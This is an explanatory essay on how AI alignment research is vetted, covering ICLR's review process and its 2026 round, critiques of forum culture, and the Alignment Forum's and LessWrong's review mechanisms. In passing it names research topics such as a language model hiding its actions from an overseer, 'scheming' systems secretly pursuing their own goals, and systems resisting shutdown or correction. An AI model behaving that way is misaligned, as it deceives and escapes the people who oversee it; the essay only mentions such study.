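# Peer review of AI safety and alignment research and its failure modes

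## How alignment research is judged

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and of how AI systems might come to pursue other goals. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet and would be more capable than the people who supervise them.

Some alignment researchers run experiments in which they train or prompt a language model and measure, for example, whether it hides its actions from an overseer. Someone else can rerun the experiment if they have the code, access to the model and enough money. Other researchers prove theorems about idealised agents. A reader with the right mathematics can check such a proof line by line, but the proof doesn't establish whether the idealised agent resembles any real system. The field also relies on conceptual arguments, for instance about whether a capable system would resist being switched off,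 which readers can judge only by weighing the reasoning.

In peer review, an editor or conference asks other researchers to assess a piece of research before deciding whether to publish it. In community vetting, readers judge research informally through comments, votes, curation, moderation and private feedback. Alignment research relies on both because much of it never goes through peer review.

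### One paper through a conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), posts its reviews publicly, so outsiders can follow the whole process.

Suppose a team sends ICLR 2026 a paper on detecting deception in a language model. The team must submit an abstract by 19 September 2025 and the full text by 24 September, through the website OpenReview. The main text may fill nine pages. Appendices may be any length, but reviewers need not read them. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that reviewers and authors are not shown each other's names, so the paper must be anonymous. The team may still post a version with its names on arXiv, the main public archive for papers in the field, but ICLR advises reviewers to ignore it. If anyone on the team has already published at a major venue, one such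 author must sign up to review at least three other papers.

Next, an editor or chair may reject the paper without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. The grounds are mostly procedural, such as an author's name left in the text, a main text over the length limit, or no author signed up to review. In the 2026 round, ICLR's chairs also desk-rejected every paper in which they confirmed references to nonexistent publications. ICLR partly attributes that round's unusually high desk rejection rate to this.

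Software then assigns three reviewers to each remaining paper. According to ICLR's instructions to senior area chairs, the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, may replace up to two of these reviewers and must add a fourth by hand. Assigning reviewers may be the most important step for an unusual paper, because it is hard to make up later for a reviewer who does not know the subject.

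Reviewers have about three weeks. ICLR gives them four questions to answer:

- What problem does the paper tackle?
- Is the approach well motivated and well placed in the literature?
- Do the results support the claims?
- Does the work add knowledge of value to the community?

Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, recommends acceptance or rejection, and gives scores. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an unofficial tally, lists scores for overall rating, reviewer confidence, soundness, contribution and presentation. The anonymous reviews appear on OpenReview on 11 November, where anyone can read them.

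The team now has until 3 December to answer objections, add modest experiments and upload a revised paper, and reviewers can change their scores. This stage broke down in the 2026 round, when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the replies, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. ICLR later found that overall, acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. That comparison doesn't show how individual papers fared. A team that had won over a sceptical reviewer before the freeze depended on the new area chair to read the exchange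 and give it credit.

In a normal year, the same area chair handles the paper to the end. The area chair discusses it privately with the reviewers, may call an online meeting if the case is borderline, and writes a meta-review that summarises the reviews and discussion and recommends a decision. ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* from the previous round also allow the area chair to add a personal view of the paper's merits. A senior area chair, who oversees about fifteen area chairs, then compares their recommendations to keep the standard even, and the programme chairs settle the hardest cases. The decision therefore depends on the chairs' judgement rather than an average of scores. At NeurIPS, another large conference, *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement in combining reviews "largely determines our program".

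ICLR planned to announce its decisions on 22 January 2026. An accepted paper enters the permanent record. The authors of a rejected one may submit it elsewhere, but the text, the reviews and their names stay public. ICLR gives these totals for the round, out of 19,525 valid submissions:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Desk-rejected | 779 | 4.0% |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 5,042 | 25.8% |
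| Rejected after review | 8,408 | 43.1% |
| Accepted | 5,355 | 27.4% |

(The rows add up to 59 more than the stated total, which makes no practical difference.) The conference quotes an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is the share of all submissions. It accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. The gap comes mostly from withdrawals. Authors may withdraw at any time before the decision, and a team that does so after reading bad reviews has in effect been rejected. The 27.4% rate is therefore a better guide to an author's chances than the 38.9% rate, which covers only the papers the chairs decided on.

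### Routes around the conference

Journals follow similar steps without an annual deadline, and an action editor does the area chair's job. Most journals cover older disciplines or machine learning as a whole, though the Alignment Journal began inviting papers in autumn 2026. Journals and the main conferences are archival, which means they publish the permanent version of a paper and authors may not publish the same work elsewhere. Workshops, small meetings that usually accompany a conference, mostly publish no proceedings, so a team can present early work there and still submit it to the conference later.

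Many researchers first post their work as a preprint, a public version released before or without peer review. For their survey *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed citations outward from 11 influential papers, ending with 383 papers. They acknowledge that this method leaves out a significant part of AI safety research, because arXiv is often its first outlet, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own research, and much discussion happens on forums. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and describes a widespread practice of uploading work quickly and avoiding peer review, but it cites Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh for this claim, so it is not independent evidence. Neither paper measures what share of the research is unreviewed.

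Authors who stay outside peer review may not expect that a later team can publish much the same idea without mentioning their preprint. ICLR does not count arXiv as a peer-reviewed venue and does not require authors to compare their work with papers that exist only there, so its reviewers cannot cite a rule against the omission.

A laboratory that publishes on its own website decides what checks the work gets before publication. The Alignment Forum, which hosts technical alignment research and runs alongside the discussion site LessWrong, relies on its readers to check the work. It opened on 29 October 2018 after a trial version that July, and replaced a forum from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

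Funders judge research too, and they do it before anyone else does, when there is a plan but no result. Their mistakes are harder to see because a rejected proposal may mean that nobody does the work, whereas a rejected paper still exists and someone may rediscover it. Funders also rely on the other judges. In explaining why the conference reviews papers, ICLR's chairs say that publication helps institutions allocate jobs, grant money and computing power.

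### Two kinds of error

All of these judges can make two kinds of error. They can reject work that is sound and valuable (a false rejection) or accept work that is wrong or worthless (a false acceptance). Both definitions depend on whether the work is correct and whether it is valuable. ICLR's chairs make the same distinction, calling correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. So for some rejected papers nobody can say, perhaps for years, whether the rejection was an error.

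With the same reviewers, lowering one error usually raises the other. An invented example shows why. Suppose good papers deserve a 6 out of 10 and bad papers a 4, and that a real reviewer's score scatters around the deserved one with a standard deviation of 2. The venue accepts any paper that scores at least *t*. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the two error rates are:

- good papers rejected: Φ((*t* − 6) / 2)
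- bad papers accepted: 1 − Φ((*t* − 4) / 2)

With an acceptance threshold of 5, the venue rejects 31% of the good papers and accepts 31% of the bad ones. At 4, it rejects 16% of the good papers but accepts half of the bad ones. At 6, it rejects half of the good papers and accepts 16% of the bad ones.

Reducing both errors at once takes better information. If the venue averages the scores of four reviewers whose mistakes are independent, the scatter halves, and with the bar at 5 both error rates fall to 16%. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the reviewers share, so when none of the four understands the framework a paper uses, their reviews provide little more information than a single review would.

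The trade-off between accepting bad papers and rejecting good ones has exceptions. A venue that uses its reviews poorly could reduce both errors just by combining those reviews more sensibly. Where the number of places is fixed, every bad paper accepted displaces a good one, so the two errors rise and fall together. ICLR, however, tells area chairs to judge papers on quality and not to fit a curve, so its bar for acceptance can move.

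### Why a small, fast field strains review

ICLR's chairs admit that a rapidly growing field may have too few experts to review every submission. About 20% of the submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing staff. For the 2027 round, now under way, each author may submit at most 20 papers, of which at most one may come from a team with no qualified reviewer.

Those figures cover machine learning as a whole. Alignment is a small part of it, divided into specialities whose members may not be able to read each other's work. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), in *An alignment journal coming soon*, say that some kinds of alignment research have no suitable pool of reviewers anywhere. They are launching a journal to fill that gap, so they have a stake in the gap being real. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), a paper about what "AI alignment" means, describes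 a similar problem and proposes that the major venues build separate reviewer pools for the subareas.

Conflicts of interest are also more likely in a small field. The people best able to judge a paper are often the authors' colleagues, former supervisors or rivals, and some of them sit on the panels that fund the work. Excluding them leaves even fewer qualified reviewers. Anonymity helps less than it would in a large field, because a reviewer who follows the preprints and the forum may have read the paper months earlier with the names on it. At ICLR, area chairs cannot see who the authors are, so senior area chairs are responsible for catching conflicts that the system missed.

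Reviewers also lack an agreed standard of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that alignment papers describe their limitations in prose but rarely present their uncertainty in a structured form. The evidence is a pilot study in which one person coded ten papers. The upper confidence limit for the share of papers with structured reporting is 27.8%, which is the value that results from finding it in none of the ten. This shows that structured reporting is not the norm, but the sample is too small to support many other conclusions.

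Peer review is also slow compared with AI progress. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the conference cycle at nearly seven months from submission to presentation, and cite an estimate that the capabilities of AI agents double about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, puts the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. By that measure, capabilities double more than twice during one conference cycle. The delay affects experiments most, because few people may still use the model tested by the time the results are presented, whereas theorems don't become outdated in this way.

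Rejection lengthens the wait for publication. Chen and colleagues found that rejections at NeurIPS have grown almost exponentially while acceptances have grown roughly linearly, so more papers are resubmitted and need reviewers again. ICLR has shortened its planned time from submission to decision from 120 days for 2026 to 84 days for 2027.

Researchers who agree on these problems disagree about how to fix them. Defenders of academic peer review want alignment work to go through established conferences and journals. Supporters of open discussion would have informed readers vet it on public forums. The founders of the Alignment Journal want a venue with editors, reviewers and criteria chosen for this field. Others would make review less strict, accepting more bad work so that less good work is rejected.

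## The case for academic peer review

Much of the case for academic peer review comes from critics of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. Their criticism bears on alignment because the movement funds much of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with strong ties to the movement, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

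The philosopher David Thorstad argues for peer review in a series on effective altruism's "epistemics", which he defines in *Epistemics Part 1* as the practices that shape knowledge, belief and opinion within a community. Michael Cohen, who was writing a doctorate on AI safety, made a similar argument in *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*. So did about ten anonymous effective altruists in *Doing EA Better*, which they finished soon after FTX collapsed. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors. Neither Cohen nor the anonymous group dismisses the worry about AI. Most of the group work on existential risk, and Cohen puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

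Thorstad points out that few readers can check a specialist article for themselves, so journals recruit reviewers who can. Journals keep the reviewers anonymous so that they can speak frankly, and consider their reports when deciding whether and in what form to publish the article. Thorstad contrasts his blog posts, which take him about four hours and which nobody vets, with his papers, which take about four months before reviewers see them.

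There is some evidence that peer review works. In Mark Ware's survey of researchers, 89% said that it had improved their last published paper. Li and Agha (2015) found that among projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health, those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers submitted to four leading economics journals drew more citations when reviewers had recommended them more strongly. So reviewers' opinions predict later influence, at least in medicine and economics. But citations measure attention, and mistaken papers can be widely cited too. These studies also didn't measure whether a second set of reviewers would have made the same choices.

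Cohen's main argument, which doesn't depend on such evidence, is that when many people try hard to answer a practical question, a small group should trust their consensus over its own reasoning. Many communities have wanted a good way to establish the truth together, nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it. He concludes that alignment researchers should use it too, even if nobody can explain exactly why it works.

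This argument holds only if disciplines keep peer review because it works and would switch to something better. A former neuroscientist disputes that in a comment on David Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a post urging alignment researchers to write for academic audiences. The commenter says someone proposed open publication with public comments for neuroscience in about 2003, and that the field stays with journals because it is locked in. Cohen says people who think they have a better system should test it against peer review, to a standard that would satisfy economists.

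### Independence from the author's circle

In a small field, the people who read a draft may share a funder, an office or a house with its author. Transformer describes AI safety researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London who work, live and socialise with one another and with their funders. It also quotes researchers who worry about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They say most of these studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon and so may read too much into what they see.

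Criticism inside such a circle can be risky for the critic. *Doing EA Better* says that when Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the movement's approach to existential risk, several senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. An anonymous reviewer from another field has less to lose. Thorstad therefore doubts the reviews that Open Philanthropy used to commission for its own reports. The foundation paid the reviewers and tended to tell authors who had reviewed their work, which gave the reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

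The argument depends on outsiders being less biased, but they may just have different biases. Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A reviewer who shares that opinion is outside the author's circle but has already judged the subject.

Outside review also comes too late to correct bias in what a company chooses to submit, because journal reviewers can't assess results they never receive. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's research before release, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look.

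### Domain expertise

Thorstad's second complaint is that anyone can comment on a forum, whereas journals usually pick reviewers who have a doctorate and several publications in the subject. *Doing EA Better* calls for expert reviewers from outside the movement, because its members mostly studied the same few subjects, such as philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. It also accuses the movement of choosing its experts selectively, by citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an authority when he warns about AI but ignoring equally eminent climate scientists who give similar warnings about their own field.

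Academic peer review can help alignment research only if some established discipline already has the relevant expertise. Specialists in learning theory can check a theorem about reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). It is much less clear that any discipline has the expertise to judge an argument that a future system would hide its goals during training. Philosophers can test the reasoning and machine learning researchers can test the assumptions about training, but neither group has a record of being right about such systems. An editor may therefore find qualified reviewers for parts of the paper but nobody who can judge whether the whole argument succeeds.

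### Contact with earlier literature

Researchers who don't read other fields may repeat those fields' mistakes. *Doing EA Better* gives the example of disaster research, which decades ago stopped treating hazards one at a time and turned to reducing people's vulnerability to hazards in general. It says that effective altruism's work on existential risk started over with the older approach, and that few of the people doing this work seem to know that the discipline of futures studies exists.

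Alignment research itself draws similar complaints. According to Transformer, some researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a neural network compute) tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Another reader of *Publish or perish* noticed forum discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before.

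Reviewers can catch duplicated research only if they know the earlier work. Reviewers from other fields can spot work in those fields that alignment researchers have missed, but they may know little of what alignment researchers have already written on forums and in preprints. Review of a finished draft also comes too late to save the author from repeating work that someone else did years ago. Some advocates of outside review therefore want experts to comment on research proposals as well as finished drafts.

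### Credibility with governments and other scientists

Thorstad says that many academics stop reading when they see confident claims about AI killing everyone and notice that the people making them often lack academic credentials and haven't been through peer review. If he is right, even sound work loses much of its audience when it appears only on a forum.

Cohen applies the same reasoning to governments. Officials have no time to become experts in every technical subject, so they need someone else to separate good claims from bad ones. He thinks researchers should investigate unreviewed ideas that would matter if true and try to turn them into papers, while officials should wait for the papers before accepting the ideas. He admits that a president who followed this rule would at first have wrongly ignored the case for AI risk, but thinks the rule would serve that president well in most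 other cases.

All of this depends on outsiders treating peer review as a mark of quality. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest, and credits peer review, credentials and long training with earning that trust. The survey result doesn't show how much of the trust comes from peer review. Machine learning researchers may not give peer review much weight. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

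The credibility argument would also hold if reviewers caught no errors, as long as outsiders still trusted them. It therefore explains why authors should seek peer review, but doesn't show that readers should trust the result.

### Why votes and comments are no substitute

Forum readers do criticise what they read, so defenders of peer review have to explain why that isn't enough. *Doing EA Better* objects to how the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, counts votes. Users with high scores get heavier votes, in some cases worth 10 or 16 times an ordinary one, and the site hides comments whose score falls too low. Suppose a comment stands at −5 after 15 votes. If all votes counted equally, five readers liked it and ten didn't. With weighted votes, thirteen ordinary users may have liked it but been outweighed by two senior users whose votes count for nine points each. *Doing EA Better*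 proposes one vote per person, which would fix the weighting but wouldn't ensure that voters had relevant expertise.

Thorstad and Cohen object that forum critics have no power, because a comment arrives after publication and the author may ignore it. Cohen adds that when an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the argument.

Cohen thinks false beliefs spread when someone posts an intuitive argument for a claim and readers agree that it is worth looking into. After enough people have said so, the claim sounds plausible, and others start research that assumes it is true. His example is the belief that a sufficiently advanced AI trained only to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. Cohen thinks this is false and says that nobody has defended it in a peer-reviewed paper or an academic book, whereas he has published a peer-reviewed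 argument that advanced reinforcement learners would probably do so under certain conditions. The belief about imitators could still be true even though it has not passed the test he proposes.

These critics leave room for open discussion. *Doing EA Better* praises blog posts for opening discussions to more people, and it would accept a "genuinely equivalent" process in place of peer review. Cohen defines peer review broadly enough to include general agreement among everyone with the expertise to follow a piece of work, so he counts Einstein's theory of general relativity as having passed it. By that definition, a forum could provide peer review if enough experts read it and settled their disagreements there.

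### What the peer-reviewed literature contains

The survey by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh shows that academic venues publish a good deal of AI safety research, so sending them more would not be pointless. They ran a database search for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and sorted the final 383 by the risk each one addressed. The table lists these risks from most to least common.

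| Risk | Example of the work |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that cope with mislabelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Methods for interpreting a model's inner workings |
| System misspecification | Removing particular data from a trained model |
| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models with human feedback |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that avoid dangerous actions while learning |
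| Adversarial attacks | Defences against inputs designed to fool a model |
| Non-stationary distributions | Adapting when the data change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Whether an agent accepts correction or alters itself |

Most of this work is practical. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that roughly two-thirds of papers propose or test a concrete safeguard, and that only a very small fraction deal explicitly with human extinction. About a tenth of the papers present algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

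The survey shows that established venues have accepted theoretical work on agents that resist correction, a topic central to alignment. But such work falls in the smallest category, while the largest concerns noisy data, which most alignment researchers would consider outside their field. The search terms partly explain this, because "robust" matches many ordinary machine learning papers. The survey can't show whether reviewers rejected alignment papers or alignment researchers never submitted them.

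Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's survey mostly leaves out preprints and forum posts, so they suggest a fuller study that would also analyse LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, so it misses nearly three years of work on far more capable models.

### Delay, unsuitable reviewers and side issues

The most common objection is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described how someone who expects human-level AI within two years feels there is no time to stand around writing papers.

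Defenders answer that authors can share their results while they wait. One commenter on *Publish or perish* recommends posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal for feedback, and deciding after the reviews whether to continue. That removes most of the delay, although an author who withdraws after the reviews gets feedback but not the credibility of publication. Cohen also argues that careful checking takes time under any system, so the delay doesn't prove that peer review is inefficient. He is right, but that doesn't show that the present delay is justified.

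Researchers who post a preprint still have to spend time writing the paper. Another commenter on the same post estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for research and for discussion with other specialists. Defenders of peer review reply that researchers publish too little, because they consider their own time and effort but overlook the benefit to everyone who could build on a published paper. The commenter thinks researchers have an incentive to publish too much, because papers bring jobs, grants and status. Both sides are guessing from incentives, and neither has measured whether alignment researchers publish too much or too little.

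Critics also say that few reviewers understand alignment. Cohen responds that authors should choose their venue carefully. He suggests the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, *AI Magazine*, and the philosophy journal *Synthese*, and advises authors to look at where other safety researchers have published. His own argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction passed review at a venue associated with AAAI. Such work can therefore get through review, though one success is little evidence of an author's usual chances.

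Even a well-chosen reviewer may dwell on side issues. Someone who can't tell whether a conceptual argument is sound can still ask for another experiment or a longer discussion of related work, and an author who wants to be published will probably comply. Authors may also adapt their research to what reviewers can check. A reader of Cohen's post made this complaint about one of Cohen's published results, a theorem that a certain kind of agent won't aim to kill everyone. The reader thought the proof relied on assumptions that made the mathematics manageable but the result much less relevant. Cohen replied that turning impractical algorithms into practical ones is ordinary computer science, and that alignment researchers had barely tried.

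Some advocates want research organisations to pay outside experts directly. An organisation could then avoid unsuitable reviewers by choosing people who know the subject, and could ask them to concentrate on the main claim. A mathematician who reviews for journals says that a paper takes 10 to 15 hours, so the cost would be small compared with most research budgets. The mathematician doubts that good reviews could arrive within ten days, because journals usually allow reviewers 60 to 90 days.

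Paid reviews can supply expertise and knowledge of earlier work, but they are weaker on independence. Thorstad has never heard of Open Philanthropy abandoning a report after bad reviews, and a reviewer who can't stop publication is in much the same position as a forum commenter. An organisation could meet part of his objection by letting someone else choose the reviewers, keeping their names from the authors, and agreeing beforehand to publish the reviews even if they are unfavourable.

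## The case for open discussion on forums

Wei Dai argued for forums in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, a LessWrong post that predates the Alignment Forum. Dai developed updateless decision theory, an account of how an agent should choose, and thinks he probably wouldn't have done so without mailing lists and forums to motivate him and give him feedback.

Dai was answering people who defend peer review because it saves time. They said that without it, cranks and long-refuted ideas would overwhelm researchers. Dai replied that forum readers can deal with this easily. He judges articles in his own speciality himself, and for others he looks at the votes and comments to decide whether they deserve more attention.

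Dai thinks a forum is also less likely to overlook good work. At a conference, three or four reviewers read a paper, and they usually reject it if they don't see its value. On a forum, every specialist can read it, and only one has to recognise its promise and tell the others. If one specialist in ten would recognise the value of an unusual paper, the chance that at least one of *k* readers does so is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 34% for four reviewers and 96% for thirty forum readers.

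The same arithmetic applies to bad work. If one reader in twenty would admire a worthless paper, there is a 79% chance that at least one of thirty readers will admire it. Dai's system therefore relies on other readers to correct that admirer in the comments.

Dai also argues that people comment more carefully in public because a careless remark damages their reputation. Thorstad, by contrast, wants reviewers to be anonymous so that they can speak frankly. Commenting in public may discourage lazy criticism, but it may also discourage honest criticism of someone who could later fund or hire the critic.

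One academic who read the post disagreed that cranks are easy to filter out. He said filtering takes so much effort that academics had given up, and that he had given up on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics could read only posts with many votes or praise from people they trust. That would save time, but those academics would no longer see all the work in their field and would miss unusual posts that nobody had noticed yet.

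Dai expects all institutions to have some bad incentives. He wants forums to exist alongside other institutions with different incentives, so that they don't all overlook the same ideas.

### How the Alignment Forum vets work

The LessWrong team, which built and runs the Alignment Forum, says in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to help researchers work together. A forum, however, can publish work immediately, let many readers rate it, and make it easy to share. The team thought a forum was the most promising way for a field without settled methods to develop standards.

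According to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), a launch notice from the alignment research institute MIRI, the forum also had to give newcomers a way to learn and take part, and give established researchers space to talk to one another. To meet both needs, the team limited who could post on the forum directly and connected it to LessWrong, which is open to everyone.

Suppose the team with the paper on detecting deception posts its results on the forum instead of waiting for ICLR. Under the 2021 rules, if the author is one of the forum's 50 to 100 members, the post immediately appears on both the forum and LessWrong. A non-member's post immediately appears on LessWrong and joins a queue for the forum. Administrators accept or reject it within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence. They can consider the reaction on LessWrong, so a post that several members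 are already discussing will probably be accepted. Members can also promote any LessWrong post or comment to the forum themselves.

This check is much faster than a conference's but also much weaker. The administrators decide whether a post belongs on the forum, and nobody has to verify its results.

Becoming a member is harder than getting a post accepted. The LessWrong team says that doing very good professional work on alignment isn't enough. It usually invites people only after several members have become excited about their research. The bar is high partly because members act more as curators than authors, choosing what others will read.

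The Alignment Forum team tolerates "some false negatives", meaning posts it wrongly rejects, so that researchers can trust what they find on the forum. These mistakes do less harm than a journal's wrongful rejections because the rejected posts stay on LessWrong, where anyone can read and discuss them. But a researcher who reads only the Alignment Forum will still miss them.

Before the queue existed, an interpretability researcher complained that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum. An administrator replied that the researcher did not yet meet the bar for membership, but admitted that he might have a blind spot about interpretability because much of that work appeared in computer science venues he didn't follow. So the forum's gatekeepers, like conference reviewers, can misjudge work they don't know well.

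Each post has one score that combines votes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and another that reflects only the votes of Alignment Forum users. LessWrong shows both, so readers can see whether alignment researchers liked a post as much as the wider audience did.

Votes have an advantage over reviews because there can be many more of them. The Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority voting, shows when more votes help. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the larger group does worse, because a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%. Forum voters also see the current score before they vote, so their judgements aren't independent.

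Comments carry more information than votes. By 2021 the forum had about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, or four to five comments per post. An ICLR paper gets about as many reviews, but a forum comment may be a single sentence or a reply to another comment.

### The LessWrong Review

People vote mostly in the first days after a post appears, when nobody knows whether it will prove useful, so LessWrong holds an annual review of older posts. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, Oliver Habryka, one of the forum's founders, describes this process and invites researchers to review alignment posts from 2021.

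Users first nominate posts and cast non-binding preliminary votes to help show which posts most need attention. They then write reviews and vote again, and Habryka thinks this second vote has real stakes. In the round for 2021, users nominated 88 alignment posts. The early leaders included a technical report from the Alignment Research Center on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows. Users could also nominate work published elsewhere, but the organisers did little to encourage this, so the process mainly judged what the two sites had published.

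The reviews in *Reviews (All Years)* vary a great deal. One discusses Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, which counts a system as aligned if it is trying to help its user, even if its mistakes cause harm. In another, an author guesses that their own post saved one line of interpretability research between 0.1 and 4 months. A conference reviewer couldn't make that kind of estimate, because a paper under review has not yet had any influence. Still, the top of the author's range is forty times the bottom, and authors have a reason to think well of their own posts.

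The delay makes the review less useful for catching errors, because other researchers may already have built on them. One of its organisers suggested that detailed criticism helps most soon after publication, while a review two years later is better for judging a post's overall importance.

### The 2021 review trial

Three forum users, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, tried to provide more thorough reviews. They wanted to find out what peer review for alignment might look like, as they explain in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*. The project was unofficial, but members of the LessWrong team supported it.

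In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi (2021) admitted that he didn't know how to review a forum post well. Like many people, he tended to comment on posts close to his own research or write down his own ideas. He and two others planned to review many posts in depth and ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped, hoping to learn enough to write guidelines for an official review process. Any research post was eligible, which excluded podcast transcripts and links to surveys.

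The researcher John Wentworth suggested reviewing only the posts whose authors ask for it. He argued that a forum must tolerate incomplete ideas, because much alignment research is still a search for the right concepts. But he thought an author confident in a claim should be able to invite everyone to attack it, and that readers should trust the claim more if it survives. He offered five of his own posts for this. Shimi similarly suggested that authors could request a review of polished work and receive a tag showing that the post had passed. A conference, by contrast, judges every submission by much the same process, however mature the idea is.

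Daniel Kokotajlo recommended starting with the posts with the most votes, since flaws in popular posts do more damage. Collman wanted to include research agendas, but worried that reviewers might favour the ones that are clear and easy to justify. If he is right, even a review process designed for alignment could cause premature rejection by discouraging ideas that their authors can't yet explain well.

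Several authors in the thread had received little response to their work. Charlie Steiner had got no feedback on one of his posts. Gordon Seidoh Worley couldn't tell whether readers had ignored his method because they disagreed with it or because they found it obvious. Kokotajlo had received less feedback than he expected on what he considered his most important post about when advanced AI might arrive. Shimi had asked for posts that needed reviews, so the thread is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that posting in public doesn't guarantee a response from specialists.

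The three then reviewed Kokotajlo's post, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a thought experiment about what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo had warned that it was less suited to technical review than another of his posts, which made a more precise logical argument. Such a post has no proof or experiment to check, so reviewers have to judge whether its scenarios are plausible. The review received 21 comments, so it at least brought the post more of the discussion Kokotajlo wanted.

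When Habryka made his appeal about two years later, the trial had not produced an official review process, and he was still asking how to create one.

### Whether reviewers would catch what authors miss

Habryka wrote that many people had told him they wanted more review of alignment research. He agreed that it would be valuable but hesitated to create anything official, because researchers without a common paradigm have trouble agreeing on standards of quality. He hoped that the LessWrong Review could serve as a trial and a stopgap.

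He had named Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, among the people who had discussed this wish with him. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He thought much alignment work was confused or made claims without arguing for them. But he said reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he didn't expect they would. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said he felt the same way about a review on the Alignment Forum.

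Collman answered that reviewers need only make different mistakes from authors, not fewer. Suppose an author finds 80% of the errors in a draft and a reviewer finds only 50%. If they miss errors independently, the reviewer catches half of those the author missed, and the share of errors left in the draft falls from 20% to 10%. If the reviewer finds only errors the author also finds, the share stays at 20%.

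Shah agreed that he had overstated his point, but still predicted that reviewers wouldn't catch many problems. In his experience, commenters on the two sites rarely engaged with details, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge a machine learning paper in detail. He also expected reviewers to repeat old arguments about whether a type of research was worth doing. Academic reviewers usually deal with that question quickly and spend most of their effort on the details.

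Collman's argument is correct, but it doesn't show that suitable reviewers exist. People who share an author's assumptions may overlook the same errors. People with a different background would make different mistakes, but may not understand the work well enough to find the author's. Another participant noted that a specialist in abstract theories of agents might struggle to criticise an interpretability paper in detail, although an outsider might see some errors more easily.

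The participants also disagreed about whether publishing conflicting reviews would help. One of the review's organisers thought readers should know when researchers disagree about a highly rated post. Shah said everyone already knew that alignment researchers disagree about which work is valuable. He thought it would be more useful to identify which technical claims were in dispute. He estimated he had spent about six months in total debating the deeper disagreements, and thought the main obstacle was finding a way to make progress on them.

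### Votes and attention

Another commenter on Habryka's post thought LessWrong was probably worse for AI safety research than academic publishing. He said that people stop reading a post after a few days, or perhaps weeks, unless moderators feature it or it gets a very high score, and that they often upvote it after reading only the title. He argued that citations accumulate slowly and are a much better sign that a paper is useful. He wanted the forum to rank research by links from later posts and by ratings from people who had written full reviews.

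He gave no data for this comparison, and nobody else in the exchange gave figures on how votes relate to later citations or expert judgements of quality. Citations partly reflect attention too. Researchers could test this by asking specialists who haven't seen the scores to rate posts from a single year, then checking whether early votes or later links better predict the ratings.

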